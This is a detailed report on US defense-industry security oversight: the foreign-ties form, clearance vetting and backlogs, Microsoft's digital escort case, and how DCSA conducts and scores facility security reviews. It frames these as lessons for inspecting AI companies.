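The revised SF 328 came out in 2025, and cleared companies were still objecting to it a year later. At a public meeting of the program's advisory committee on March 18, 2026, Jane Dinkel, who spoke for industry's working group on vetting companies, asked DCSA to narrow the form's question about foreign agreements.

In the Information Security Oversight Office's *Transcript for the NISPPAC Public Meeting on March 18, 2026* (2026), Dinkel said companies can take months to coordinate internally and complete the form. The Defense Department's estimate, printed on the form, is an average of 100 minutes. Dinkel doubted that DCSA would care about an unclassified agreement with a consultant in Costa Rica, although the question as written covers it.

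On the form, a company with many foreign dealings can give totals by country instead of listing each one, if the dealings are unrelated to defense or nuclear work and bring in under 5% of its gross income. But it must always identify foreign suppliers whose products or services it uses in government contracts. It must also name any foreign person who substantially helps run the business, for example by providing legal, recruiting or IT services. A company that operates worldwide could still have to list a great many of these suppliers and people.

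Dinkel's other complaint was about how long companies have to report a significant change in foreign ties. The regulation sets no deadline in days, but DCSA and industry have settled on 30 days. Dinkel asked for longer and suggested that companies could meanwhile alert their DCSA representative by email.

Other speakers complained of slow government decisions. The Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026) record one industry member saying that accrediting a facility takes 12 to 18 months, and another saying that a policy on clearances for key managers had been in development for more than three years. DCSA said it was finishing a handbook that should reduce the number of rejected sponsorship packages.

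These complaints show what cleared companies object to even when they want the work. Dinkel accepted that DCSA should examine foreign ties, but objected to questions about ordinary commercial dealings that seemed irrelevant to secrets. Inspectors checking an AI agreement would probably ask a lot about ordinary commercial business. However, Dinkel was speaking for cleared industry in general, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google may have different views.

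### Duties after the clearance

A clearance has no fixed expiry date, but it brings continuing duties. Under the Department of Defense's manual, a cleared defense contractor must:

- write promptly to the FBI about actual or possible espionage, sabotage or terrorism at any of its sites;
- tell DCSA about damaging information on cleared employees, suspicious approaches to them, and any loss or suspected compromise of secrets;
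- report changes in ownership, key managers or foreign ties, including talks that could reasonably lead to foreign control;
- report cyber incidents on classified systems immediately, with a sample of any malicious software it has isolated;
- run an insider threat program and train cleared employees every year;
- give investigators personnel files on request and a place to interview employees privately during working hours;
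- inspect its own security program at least once a year and keep the written report for DCSA's next review.

The senior manager must certify to DCSA each year that the company has done its self-inspection and taken corrective action, and that management fully supports the program. When the company loses classified information, it must name whoever was mainly responsible in its final report and describe any discipline. A company generally can't be liable for defamation for making a report about an employee that the rules require.

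The hyperscalers get practice from these duties in keeping records for inspectors and reporting their own failures. But a company can meet all of these duties without telling DCSA how it uses its commercial data centers or what AI models it trains there.

### What a company can refuse

A company can turn down sponsorship, and it can leave directors and sites out of the arrangement if they don't need access to classified information. It can appeal a finding that it is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). It can ask for a waiver from a rule, but it has to explain why the rule is impractical, propose another safeguard and wait for approval. If two agencies duplicate a review, the company is supposed to report the duplication to the Information Security Oversight Office.

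The government's demands also have some limits. After a cyber incident, the Defense Department can ask for access to a contractor's equipment, but the contractor has to provide it only so that investigators can find out whether defense information was taken from the network and, if so, what information.

A company can't refuse a security review and keep its clearance. It may decline to fill in SF 328, but then DCSA cannot decide on its clearance. It could also lose some unclassified defense contracts, because the Defense Department planned to extend the form to them, according to Crowell & Moring's *New SF-328 for Foreign Ownership, Control, and Influence Assessments Approved, Publication Imminent* (2025).

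DCSA can penalize a cleared company in stages. It can invalidate the clearance, for instance if the company won't negotiate a remedy for FOCI. The company then cannot bid for or win new classified contracts, and can continue existing ones only if the customer agrees. If it remains unable or unwilling to protect classified information, DCSA can revoke the clearance, and the company must return or dispose of all its classified material. A cloud provider would then have to close its classified regions, but could still sell commercial cloud services.

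## Personnel clearances and the Microsoft digital escort case

After a company gets its facility clearance, the people who will handle secrets still need personnel clearances. A personnel clearance is the government's decision that someone is eligible for access to classified information up to a given level. The engineers and technicians who run a classified region need one, as do the company's key managers.

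Under the Department of Defense's manual, an eligible person may read a particular document only if they have signed a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know, meaning that their work requires the information. A technician with a Top Secret clearance might replace disks in a Top Secret region every day without permission to read anything on them.

### How someone gets a clearance

People cannot apply on their own. An employer or agency with classified work puts them forward, and the case goes through several stages:

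1. The applicant fills in Standard Form 86, a long questionnaire about their past that covers homes, jobs, relatives, debts, drug use and foreign contacts.
2. Investigators, usually from DCSA, check records and interview people who know the applicant.
3. A separate official, the adjudicator, weighs the results and decides.
4. If the government intends to refuse, it sends a statement of reasons, which a contractor's employee can contest before an administrative judge.

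Intelligence agencies can add a polygraph test and a psychological or medical exam. According to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Intelligence Community security clearance process*, job applicants can expect the process to take 9 to 12 months on average, and an existing clearance may not shorten it. That guidance is for the agencies' own recruits, but contractors' staff on intelligence work can face similar steps.

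The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals handles contractors' cases and reports to the Defense Department's general counsel, not to DCSA. It also reviews statements of reasons, and in the year to March 2026 it rejected 90 of 1,024 for errors of fact or law, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's minutes of that month's advisory committee meeting.

Few cases get that far. The director of the appeals office told the same meeting that 98% of applications and reinvestigations end in a favorable decision. For most applicants, the main obstacle is the wait. The rate is probably high partly because of who applies. Companies have little reason to sponsor someone they expect to fail, and people with a lot to hide may not want an investigator talking to their neighbors. The rate also includes people who already had a clearance and kept it.

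### Waiting times and the backlog

In September 2026, DCSA gave the advisory committee its latest averages for people in industry seeking a first clearance. ClearanceJobs, a news and jobs site for cleared workers, reported them by stage:

| Clearance | Starting the case | Investigation | Decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | 21 days | 59 days | 117 days | 197 days |
| Top Secret | 20 days | 97 days | 126 days | 243 days |

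The decision now takes longer than the investigation for both Top Secret and Secret clearances, even though the adjudicator mostly works from a file that someone else has put together. DCSA explained in March that its investigators had finished many old cases, which all reached the adjudicators at about the same time. At that point, 3,000 Top Secret cases and 9,000 Secret ones were awaiting a decision.

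It is hard to tell how much the total wait has grown. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) gave 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret in the last quarter of 2025, but those figures left out the slowest 10% of cases, and DCSA has since switched to an average of all cases. GAO also found inaccurate or incomplete figures in the clearance data for spring 2024, partly because of a DCSA calculation error, and some of the time at the start of a case went unmeasured.

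Investigations got faster for a while. The Performance Accountability Council's *FY26 Q2 Personnel Vetting QPR* (2026), a progress report from the interagency body in charge of vetting reform, put them at 57 days for Top Secret and 44 for Secret in early 2026, the best times in more than a decade. These figures again cover only the fastest 90% of cases, and they include government staff as well as contractors.

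But the number of pending investigations then rose again, from 98,000 in January to more than 152,000 by the spring quarter, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). The military and other agencies had submitted more requests, and the government's continuous checks on people who already had clearances also added work.

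The council estimates that about 80% of people going through vetting can start work before the final decision, because their agency makes a preliminary one from the application, fingerprints and a few quick checks. Only about half of the agencies supplied data for the estimate. It also covers the whole vetted workforce, including people who never handle classified information, so it doesn't show how many new hires could go straight to work in a classified region.

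### Continuous vetting

The government used to reinvestigate cleared people every few years. In the early 2020s it largely replaced this with continuous vetting, in which automated checks of criminal, financial and other records send an alert when they find a possible problem. ClearanceJobs reported that about 984,000 people in industry are enrolled, roughly a quarter of everyone in DCSA's current program.

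DCSA is also enrolling people in Rap Back, an FBI service that can report a new arrest or other criminal record for someone whose fingerprints are on file. It is starting with people whose prints have been on file since May 2018, then going back to June 2010, and enrolling everyone else last.

Someone has to look into every alert, even a trivial one. The number of alerts waiting for an investigator to resolve them rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in a single quarter of 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council. While an alert is open, the employee can often stay in the same job but may be unable to move to a new one. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that LaToya Coleman of the defense contractor ManTech asked DCSA to say how long alerts should take and to involve the company's security officer. DCSA sometimes contacts the employee directly,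 and the security officer only hears about the problem later.

Cleared people must also report their own foreign travel and certain foreign contacts under a directive known as SEAD 3. Defense contractors had until August 2022 to start submitting the travel reports. Employers must report what the Department of Defense's manual calls adverse information, which includes anything that reflects badly on a cleared employee's integrity or character, or suggests that the employee may be less able to protect secrets.

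The vetting is quite intrusive, but mostly for the employees, who fill in the questionnaire and give up some privacy in exchange for a job. The company puts up with delay and paperwork but reveals little about its own technology. A hyperscaler's willingness to have its staff vetted is therefore only weak evidence that it would let an inspector examine its machines.

### Staffing an air-gapped region

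Because of the air gap and the citizenship rule, a company that loses a specialist in a Secret region can't borrow one from its office in Dublin or Hyderabad. An American colleague without a clearance would have to get one first, which takes an average of six and a half months for Secret and eight months for Top Secret.

Hiring someone who is already cleared is much quicker. The Performance Accountability Council reported that DCSA takes about two days to approve a vetted person's move between Defense Department organizations at the same or a lower level.

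Intelligence work can still add a delay, because someone has to formally grant the person access to sensitive compartmented information. Contractors have complained for more than a year about how the military departments handle this. In March 2026, a Defense Department official said an Air Force pilot program had cut processing time by 60 to 80% and recovered about $100 million a year in billable working time for companies.

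A clearance is worth money to an employer even if the person who holds it lacks the right skills. Microsoft relied for years on such people in clouds one level below the classified ones.

### How the digital escorts worked

In July 2025, ProPublica, a nonprofit investigative newsroom, reported that engineers in China had been helping to maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems for nearly a decade. The department requires the people who handle its sensitive cloud data to be US citizens, US nationals or permanent residents. Microsoft worked around this rule by having Americans with security clearances, called digital escorts, enter the foreign engineers' commands.

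The systems held sensitive but unclassified information at Impact Levels 4 and 5, including some that directly supported military operations. ProPublica did not report any use of escorts in Microsoft's Secret or Top Secret clouds, and DISA said escorts worked in "select unclassified environments". Escorting this way would be very hard across an air gap, where nobody can paste in a command from a video call.

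Typically, when something needed fixing, an engineer in China filed a ticket to take on the work. A cleared American escort in the United States picked up the ticket and met the engineer on Microsoft Teams. The engineer briefly described the task, such as updating a firewall, and sent the commands. The escort, who alone had direct access to the system, copied them into the federal cloud.

The escorts often couldn't tell what the commands did. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the arrangement, told ProPublica that an escort would have no idea if a script named "fix_servers.sh" was malicious. Insight Global, a staffing company that supplied escorts to Microsoft, advertised the job in January 2025 starting at $18 an hour. The main requirement was a Secret clearance, while specific technical skills were only preferred. One Insight Global escort said the team of about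 50 handled hundreds of interactions a month with engineers in China.

A clearance is a judgment about whether a person can be trusted with secrets. The escorts may well have deserved that trust, but they also had to supervise software engineers who knew far more than they did. Under federal guidance on maintenance by uncleared or foreign workers, written with on-site repairs in mind, escorts were already supposed to be technically qualified as well as cleared.

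### Why Microsoft chose escorts

Microsoft seems to have used escorts mainly to save money and time. Its cloud depended on engineers at its large operations in India, China and the European Union. Indy Crowley, a Microsoft program manager who dealt with federal officials, told ProPublica that the Defense Department had suggested hiring US citizens to maintain its cloud. Crowley considered this unworkable because the extra labor would have made the move to the cloud too expensive for the government. Pradeep Nair, a former vice president, said the escorts let the company "go to market faster".

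A former Microsoft employee who worked on cybersecurity strategy opposed the escort plan as too risky. A project manager who helped recruit the first escorts, around 2016, doubted that people on such low pay would have the skills to spot trouble. One of the escorts later raised the same problem with Microsoft repeatedly, most recently in April 2025.

Microsoft argued that the escorts were one of several safeguards. It said that foreign staff had no direct access to customer data or systems, that a Microsoft employee in the United States reviewed requests, and that automated checks looked for dangerous code. Nair added that the system logged activity and called the remaining risk minimal. Erickson said an engineer could have disrupted only a limited range of systems. ProPublica did not find that any of the engineers had attacked the government, but acknowledged that this would be difficult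 to know.

These safeguards make sabotage more likely to be noticed, but logs mostly help after the event. The escort who spoke to ProPublica was sure that a malicious update would eventually be discovered, but had no idea whether that would happen before it did damage. The engineers could also learn how the federal cloud worked without doing anything that would set off an alarm.

Tom Schiller, a former Insight Global contractor, had also warned the government directly. In 2024, he complained to a Defense Department hotline and wrote to several members of Congress. DISA's inspector general interviewed Schiller and three other people connected to the company, then closed the case that August and referred the information to DISA's management. When ProPublica asked DISA about digital escorts the following year, a spokesperson at first could not find anyone there who had heard of them.

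### What Microsoft had told the government

Within days of the report, Microsoft announced that teams in China would no longer provide technical help for Defense Department clouds. The announcement came a few hours after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised to look into the practice, ProPublica reported. The Pentagon began a two-week review. Microsoft had kept the arrangement going for almost ten years, but was able to drop the Chinese part of it in a week once the practice was public.

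In a follow-up that July, ProPublica found that engineers in China had also supported a less sensitive government cloud used by parts of the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments. Microsoft suggested that it would stop that too. Google said it had no digital escort program, and that staff who met the government's location, citizenship and clearance requirements supported its sensitive systems. AWS said it did not use personnel in China for federal contracts, a narrower statement that does not cover staff in other foreign countries.

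Microsoft said in its defense that it had disclosed the escorts in its paperwork and that the government had approved them. This was partly true. In August, ProPublica obtained the 125-page security plan that Microsoft had sent to DISA on February 28, 2025. About two-thirds of the way through, under the heading "Escorted Access", Microsoft explained that a screened operator would escort staff who needed access but lacked the required screening.

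Microsoft's plan did not mention China or foreign engineers, or say that the escorts could be contractors from a staffing company. An official reading it could reasonably have pictured an American employee whose background check was still pending. DISA reviewed and accepted the plan. Microsoft said its earlier plans had used similar wording, but neither it nor the Defense Department commented on the omissions.

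John Sherman, the department's chief information officer under President Biden, had never heard of the escorts. He blamed the failure partly on officials not asking Microsoft exactly the right question, and he also said the company should admit it was wrong. Both criticisms seem fair. Officials had a rule about citizenship and a document about access by unscreened people, but apparently nobody asked Microsoft where those people were or what citizenship they held.

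The outside assessor, Kratos, didn't fill the gap. Microsoft had hired and paid Kratos, as is usual in cloud approvals. A former Microsoft employee who had worked with Kratos said, "The government approved what we paid Kratos to tell the government to approve." Kratos vehemently denied that clients could buy a result. It said its job was to determine whether a company had documented its security controls accurately, but did not say whether Microsoft had done so in this plan.

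Microsoft had demonstrated the escort process to Kratos but never directly to federal officials. This may be the most useful detail in the case for anyone designing inspections. A government engineer who sat in on a few sessions would have heard the person at the other end of the call and could have asked where they were. Officials instead read a description written by Microsoft that left out where these people were located.

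Other reviews of Microsoft had similar trouble. A federal board investigated a 2023 attack in which Chinese hackers took about 60,000 State Department emails from Microsoft's cloud, and it blamed the company's security lapses. Two of its members told ProPublica that they did not recall the board ever discussing digital escorts. Dudley and Burke (2026) report in *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”* that reviewers at the cloud security program FedRAMP complained in 2024 that a major Microsoft product lacked proper security documentation. Microsoft had failed for years to explain fully how it protected data moving between its servers, but FedRAMP approved the product anyway.

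In the escort case, officials accepted a plan without knowing what it left out. The FedRAMP reviewers knew information was missing, but their program still gave its approval. An AI agreement that relied on companies' written declarations could fail in either of these ways, even if every company willingly agreed to be checked.

### The Pentagon's response

In late August 2025, Hegseth announced that the department had sent Microsoft a letter of concern about a "breach of trust". ProPublica noted that such a letter is milder than a cure notice, which can lead to the end of a contract if the company doesn't fix the problem. Hegseth also ordered an outside audit of the escort program and opened an investigation into the engineers in China. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the audit would check code that Chinese nationals had submitted.

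Hegseth said that Microsoft had designed the program "to comply with contracting rules" but that it exposed the department to unacceptable risk. The citizenship rule was meant to keep people whom a foreign government could pressure away from military systems. Microsoft accepted the rule and let only Americans type, but they typed what people in China told them to. A cloud company could treat an international inspection rule the same way, agreeing to it readily and then, if full compliance was expensive, looking for the cheapest interpretation that officials would accept.

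The case is less damning for the classified clouds. Microsoft staffs those with cleared citizens, and an air gap provides much of the separation that the escorts were supposed to. A company has less room to interpret a physical barrier than a rule about who has "access".

In September 2025, the department tightened its security guide for cloud providers, as ProPublica reported:

- Only people from non-adversarial countries may work on its cloud systems.
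- Escorts must be technically qualified in the system or code they are giving access to.
- Providers must keep detailed logs that identify the escort and the person escorted, with that person's country of origin, and record the commands they ran and the settings they changed.

Hegseth had written in July that foreign engineers from any country should never maintain or access the department's systems. The new rules were much less strict, and apparently let escorted engineers in India or Europe continue this work. The department had already said that such work might be an acceptable risk, depending partly on the engineer's country of origin. It probably faced the same problem as Microsoft, which was that the people who understood the software best often weren't American.

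Congress went further in December, when it barred anyone based in China or another adversarial country from the Pentagon's cloud systems, according to Dudley and Burke (2025) in *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work*. GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* identifies the provision as Section 1692 of the annual defense law and describes it as a ban on citizens of countries of concern. A Chinese citizen who works for Microsoft in Canada would be barred under GovWin's description but not under Dudley and Burke's.

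The Pentagon has said very little about what its inquiries found. In August 2025 it called its first review complete and said it had identified possible actions, but would not describe them. When ProPublica asked in December about the audit and the investigation into the engineers, the department did not respond. By late 2026 it had apparently published no findings from either, so outsiders still don't know whether anyone in China put something harmful into the code.

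## What happens in a DCSA security review

In a DCSA security review, DCSA staff question the people who handle classified information, generally in person if the site stores it. They rely much less on written descriptions than officials did in the digital escort case, when they approved Microsoft's description of its process without ever watching the process itself.

### The powers in section 117.7

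*§ 117.7 Procedures* in the Code of Federal Regulations sets out DCSA's main powers. DCSA decides what its reviews cover and how often a company must go through one to keep its clearance. It generally gives notice but may arrive unannounced. Its staff may examine the company's employees and "all areas and receptacles under the control of the contractor".

The regulation doesn't define "receptacle". In ordinary English the word covers safes, desk drawers and bags, where inspectors would look for misplaced classified papers. It is less clear whether a server counts, but DCSA's reviews cover classified computer systems either way.

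During a search, DCSA must make every effort to avoid unnecessary intrusion into employees' personal effects. Someone from the company must be present when DCSA staff look inside a container that isn't approved for classified material, such as an ordinary filing cabinet. Neither rule lets the company refuse to open a cabinet because it holds trade secrets.

Interviews are private, so employees don't have to answer in front of their managers. The company must hand over personnel files only for people under investigation.

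Federal agencies also run hotlines so that employees can report security problems outside the company without fear of reprisal. Contractors have to tell their staff about these hotlines. The complaint about Microsoft's escorts showed that a hotline helps only if someone follows up on the reports.

### How far the powers reach

"All areas" under a contractor's control probably doesn't include every Amazon warehouse and Google office. *§ 117.3 Acronyms and Definitions* in the Code of Federal Regulations defines a contractor as an entity that has received a clearance. An entity can be a whole corporation, a subsidiary, a branch or a single location, depending on where the government releases classified information. If a hyperscaler has confined its clearance to one subsidiary, the rest of the group's buildings are normally outside that contractor's control.

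The scope of a review is harder to determine when a cleared company owns both a classified data center and several commercial ones. The company controls all of them in the everyday sense, so on a literal reading DCSA could examine them all. But the company's security agreement with the Department of Defense gives DCSA access only to what the company uses to comply with the NISPOM, which doesn't include a data center that never handles classified information.

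DCSA would therefore probably struggle to justify touring a purely commercial data center unless it had reason to think classified files had ended up there. It also reviews and rates each cleared site separately, so a good rating for one building doesn't show how secure the building next door is.

DCSA has some oversight of a cleared subsidiary's parent company. The Department of Defense's *DoDM 5220.32 Volume 1* (2018), a manual for the officials who run the program, covers parents that the government has excluded from access to classified information. DCSA reviews such a parent together with its subsidiary and focuses mainly on whether the parent has reported its foreign ties. It visits the parent's premises only if it has identified a risk that merits a visit.

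Even at a cleared site, government information that is sensitive but unclassified falls outside the program. However, the regulation lets DCSA check how a company protects such information under a classified contract, provided that DCSA has first explained its criteria and methods. In answers to contractors' questions, DCSA (2021) wrote that it was not assessing companies' computer systems for such protection at the time. A company's own commercial secrets, such as the design of an AI model, are even further removed from what DCSA checks.

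### How DCSA chooses a site

After granting a clearance to a company that will store classified material, DCSA visits as soon as possible to approve the storage. A full review follows within 15 months. After that, the Department of Defense manual sets a baseline of one review every 12 months for sites that hold classified material or operate under a remedy for foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI), and one every 18 months for other sites.

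DCSA may bring a review forward or put it off according to risk, and with too few staff to keep to the baseline it has to choose. GAO describes a tool called Safeguard, which turns 17 indicators into a risk score for each site. DCSA also issues yearly guidance on which reviews to speed up or defer. The 2024 edition identified these risks, among others:

- Secret-level sites that have gone more than three years without a review;
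- sites under FOCI that have gone more than 18 months without one;
- sites working on important technologies that foreign adversaries are trying to obtain.

The heads of DCSA's field offices then set the schedule. A government customer can ask for an earlier review if it thinks its secrets may be at risk. A classified data center would presumably rank fairly high, since it stores secrets and runs large classified computer systems. If the site is on a military base, the base commander may be responsible for the review instead.

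In August 2026, the Defense Department sent GAO a plan that includes revising the manual's review schedule. The whole plan is due to be completed by the end of September 2027.

### Notice and preparation

Most companies know in advance when DCSA is coming, but DCSA's *Security Review and Ratings Terms and Definitions* also describes two kinds of review with less warning. A short-notice review gives the company between 24 and 72 hours' notice, and a no-notice review gives it less than 24. Before a no-notice review, DCSA staff must show the head of their field office specific signs that justify it.

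A "no-notice" review can therefore come with several hours' warning. That is enough time to clear a desk or lock a cabinet, but probably not to rebuild a badly configured computer system or teach 50 people a procedure they have never followed.

Reviewers already know something about a site when they arrive, because DCSA keeps a file on each one. The file covers the site's classified contracts, past violations, computer systems, foreign visitors and foreign employees, and the number of cleared employees at each level.

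The company must have its latest self-inspection report on hand. DCSA publishes the spreadsheet it uses to calculate ratings, so a security officer can work out an unofficial score beforehand.

Self-inspections vary in quality. In six of the 12 focus groups that GAO held with DCSA's regional staff, participants said a poor self-inspection generally pointed to other problems. Some said companies had "pencil whipped" the self-inspection, meaning they had filled in the form without doing the checks.

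### The visit

An industrial security representative, the company's main contact at DCSA, conducts the review. A specialist in classified computer systems usually helps, and a counterintelligence agent may contribute information about foreign threats. The review should ordinarily take no more than 30 days from the opening briefing to the closing one.

Reviewers rely mainly on interviews to find out whether people follow the written procedures and whether the procedures work. They can interview employees at other locations by phone. If important people are unavailable, DCSA may postpone the closing briefing until it has enough information.

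Reviewers also trace classified work through the company by following the life cycle of what DCSA calls a "classified contract deliverable", a product or service supplied under a classified contract. For each stage, they can list who supplies the inputs, what the company does with them and who receives the result. In a factory, they might follow a component from the drawing to the loading dock. In a data center, they might follow a failed disk from the rack to the shredder and ask at each step who touched it and how the company knows.

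The tracing helps reviewers think about how a spy might get in. They discuss likely routes with the company, such as phishing emails, job applications or a foreign visitor's tour, and look at what the company does to block them.

The Department of Defense manual adds a long list of things to check. Among other things, reviewers find out whether:

- the company has fixed the problems from the previous review;
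- new senior managers have clearances, and excluded directors really are kept away from secrets;
- the form on foreign ties is still accurate;
- subcontractors have the right clearances;
- employees with clearances still need them;
- the company destroys classified material properly, with a witness if it is Top Secret.

Reviewers concentrate on computer systems that have changed since their approval, or that the company approved itself under authority from the government. In a hyperscaler's classified region, DISA or an intelligence agency does much of this technical work instead.

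DCSA reviews some facilities remotely, mainly those that keep no classified material on site. In eight of GAO's focus groups with DCSA staff, participants said that on-site reviews were critical for finding breaches of the rules. One said that when visits resumed after the pandemic, reviewers found a great deal left undone, including software updates. Another estimated that 90% of the deviations reviewers found came from on-site visits. That figure is one person's impression, and DCSA staff have an interest in arguing for more field work. But the missed updates are fairly telling, because companies are supposed to install them routinely, whether or not anyone is coming.

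Reviews are meant to be cooperative. According to the manual, they should emphasize solving problems, and DCSA advises the company on how to improve. A reviewer who finds a gap is expected to help close it.

### Sorting the findings

Reviewers sort each breach of the rules by how much danger it creates for classified information.

| Finding | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Administrative finding | The company broke a rule, but this put no classified information at risk |
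| Serious vulnerability | Classified information is in danger, meaning that loss or compromise is possible |
| Critical vulnerability | Loss or compromise has already happened or could happen at any moment |

DCSA also labels each serious or critical vulnerability as isolated or systemic. Roughly, an isolated vulnerability is a particular lapse, while a systemic one suggests that the security program itself isn't working. DCSA uses a separate term, "serious security issue," for a serious or critical vulnerability that would affect whether the company can hold a facility clearance unless the company fixes it.

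DCSA may treat an administrative finding, even a small one, as a serious vulnerability if the company intentionally disregarded the rules or showed a pattern of negligence. Ignoring repeated warnings about one fault would probably count as an isolated serious vulnerability, while a large number of small faults would probably count as a systemic one.

Reviewers rely heavily on judgment. DCSA acknowledges that the same rule violation can be a vulnerability at one site and an administrative finding at another, because it may endanger classified information at only one of them. Reviewers write down their reasons, and the agency monitors their decisions for consistency.

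### How DCSA calculates the rating

The first test is general conformity, which a site passes if the review found no critical or systemic vulnerabilities and no serious security issues. DCSA reports that nearly all sites pass. DCSA's *Introduction to the Security Rating Score* (2024) explains the numerical method the agency has used for the steps after this test since October 1, 2024.

A site that passes starts with 100 points and gains more by meeting 20 criteria, five in each of four categories:

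| Category | What it covers | Points per criterion | Most points available |
|---|---|---|---|
| NISPOM effectiveness | How well the company carries out the manual's requirements | 5 | 25 |
| Management support | Whether managers back the security program | 5 | 25 |
| Security awareness | Whether employees understand threats and their own duties | 1 | 5 |
| Security community | Cooperation with others who work on security | 1 | 5 |

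The criteria for NISPOM effectiveness include reporting violations promptly, keeping written procedures and carrying out effective self-inspections. Reviewers award either all of a criterion's points or none.

The highest possible score is 160, but too many isolated serious vulnerabilities bring the ceiling down to 130. The number allowed depends on what the site does:

- none, if it stores no classified material;
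- one, if it stores classified material but has no classified computers;
- two, if it also has classified computers.

The allowance for serious lapses is larger at complicated sites, presumably because more can go wrong there. A classified data center can therefore have two serious lapses and still receive the top rating.

The score then determines the rating. The descriptions below come from the Department of Defense manual.

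| Rating | Score | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Superior | 151–160 | Consistently and fully follows the rules, with security of the highest caliber among similar companies |
| Commendable | 131–150 | Fully follows the rules, with strong management support |
| Satisfactory | 100–130 | Generally meets the basic requirements |
| Marginal | 70 | Has a serious weakness that could eventually contribute to a compromise |
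| Unsatisfactory | 50 | Has lost, or is about to lose, the ability to protect its secrets |

If a site fails the general conformity test, the criteria don't count. DCSA officials instead agree on a rating under the manual, and that rating determines the score. They can still choose Satisfactory, which gives the site a score of 90. This is apparently more lenient than in 2021, when DCSA told contractors that a site had to be in general conformity to be rated Satisfactory.

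A site that meets all ten five-point criteria and none of the others scores 150, one point short of Superior. A site that misses two of the five-point criteria can't reach Superior even if it meets all the others. Because of these weights, the score mostly measures whether the company follows the rules and whether its managers care, while cooperation and awareness decide close cases.

Under the previous method, DCSA rated each of the four categories separately and used the lowest as the overall rating. A company that was excellent in three categories and adequate in the fourth was rated Satisfactory overall. DCSA developed the new score with a working group from the program's advisory committee, which includes industry representatives, so cleared companies had some say in how they would be graded. DCSA tested the score on data from 40 reviews.

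### An invented example

Suppose a company called Harbor Cloud runs a data center that holds Secret information for the Defense Department. This example is invented but follows the real rules.

DCSA last reviewed the site 20 months ago and gives two weeks' notice before returning. Two industrial security representatives and a computer specialist spend three days there. They interview the senior manager, the facility security officer and a dozen technicians, and they follow a failed disk from the server room to its destruction.

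One technician mentions a colleague who moved to the company's commercial business five weeks earlier. The reviewers check the door system and find that the colleague's badge still opens the server room. The log shows that nobody has used the badge since the move. The other 60 badges belong to people who should have them.

This is a serious vulnerability rather than an administrative finding, because someone who no longer needed access could have reached running disks that held classified data. It isn't critical, because the log shows no entry and nothing suggests that one was imminent. The other 60 badges were correct, so the reviewers call it isolated. It doesn't affect the company's eligibility for a clearance, so it isn't a serious security issue, and Harbor Cloud passes the general conformity test.

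Because the site has classified computers, it may have two such vulnerabilities before the ceiling drops, so it can still score up to 160. The reviewers go through the criteria:

| Category | Criteria met | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score | | 100 |
| NISPOM effectiveness | 4 of 5 | 20 |
| Management support | 4 of 5 | 20 |
| Security awareness | 4 of 5 | 4 |
| Security community | 3 of 5 | 3 |
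| Total | | 147 |

Harbor Cloud misses the NISPOM effectiveness criterion on self-inspections because it didn't compare the badges with the staff list in its latest self-inspection. The site's score of 147 gives it a rating of Commendable.

The reviewers don't announce the rating on their last day because they first have to agree on it within DCSA. A week later they hold the closing briefing with the senior manager and the security officer, who also receives a written report of the vulnerability. The senior manager must receive formal notice of the results within 30 days of the end of the review.

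Harbor Cloud cancels the badge at once. It must also show by DCSA's deadline that it has fixed the underlying fault, for instance by having the personnel office notify security whenever someone changes jobs. Its contracts are unaffected. DCSA doesn't routinely tell customers about good ratings but will if they ask.

Three unrelated lapses of this kind would lower the ceiling to 130, and the site would be Satisfactory at best. If 20 badges had been wrong, the problem would probably be systemic, and the site would fail the general conformity test. If the former technician had gone in and copied files, the vulnerability would be critical.

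A company that disagrees with its rating can challenge it with the head of the responsible DCSA field office. DCSA says that justified challenges are rare and that it fully supports its representatives' judgment. The procedure it describes for contractors doesn't include an appeal outside the agency.

### Deadlines and follow-up reviews

The time a company has to fix a problem depends on its rating. Most companies seem to act within a few months. According to GAO, 78% of the vulnerabilities still open in September 2025 had been open for 90 days or less, and about 5% for 200 days or more. These figures leave out vulnerabilities that companies had already fixed, so they probably make companies look slower than they are.

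DCSA must follow up a poor rating with a compliance review, within 120 days of the security review that led to a Marginal rating or within 30 days of an Unsatisfactory rating. If a Marginal site has not improved, DCSA can schedule another review within 30 days or lower the rating to Unsatisfactory.

DCSA also informs the agencies whose classified information is involved. When it is considering an Unsatisfactory rating, it must tell them which contracts are affected and what the company plans to do. If a branch or subsidiary does badly, the corporate security director hears about it too. At a cloud company, news of a bad rating for one data center could therefore reach headquarters and several important customers fairly quickly.

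### Losing the clearance

A low rating alone does not stop a company from winning classified work, but the company can't win such work if DCSA suspends ("invalidates") or revokes its clearance. DCSA can do either without waiting for a review.

When DCSA invalidates a clearance, it must immediately give the company written reasons, a list of what to fix and a deadline. It also notifies the agencies that have classified contracts with the company. Each agency has 15 days to decide whether existing work may continue. Once the company has corrected the problem, DCSA restores the clearance and tells everyone it had notified that the clearance is valid again.

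If a manager who must hold a clearance loses it, the company's clearance is also at risk unless the company immediately removes the manager from the post and cuts off their access to classified information. A change of management or ownership need not lead DCSA to invalidate the company's clearance if the company can keep classified information safe while DCSA looks into the change.

If the problem persists and DCSA moves to revoke the company's clearance, it must first consult the agencies that use the company. Those agencies consider whether national security would be better served by letting the company finish its contracts. If an agency decides to let it finish, the agency and DCSA work out how to protect the remaining classified information until the work ends.

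A cloud provider has some protection that a small parts supplier may lack, because agencies can't quickly move their data elsewhere. A company that loses its clearance can try again after fixing the problem, but only if a government agency submits a new request on its behalf.

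## How many facilities are reviewed and what is found

DCSA completed 4,634 security reviews in fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 through September 2025). It oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities, so most had no review that year. These figures come from an April 2026 GAO audit of DCSA's industrial security work, which a House report on the annual defense bill had called for.

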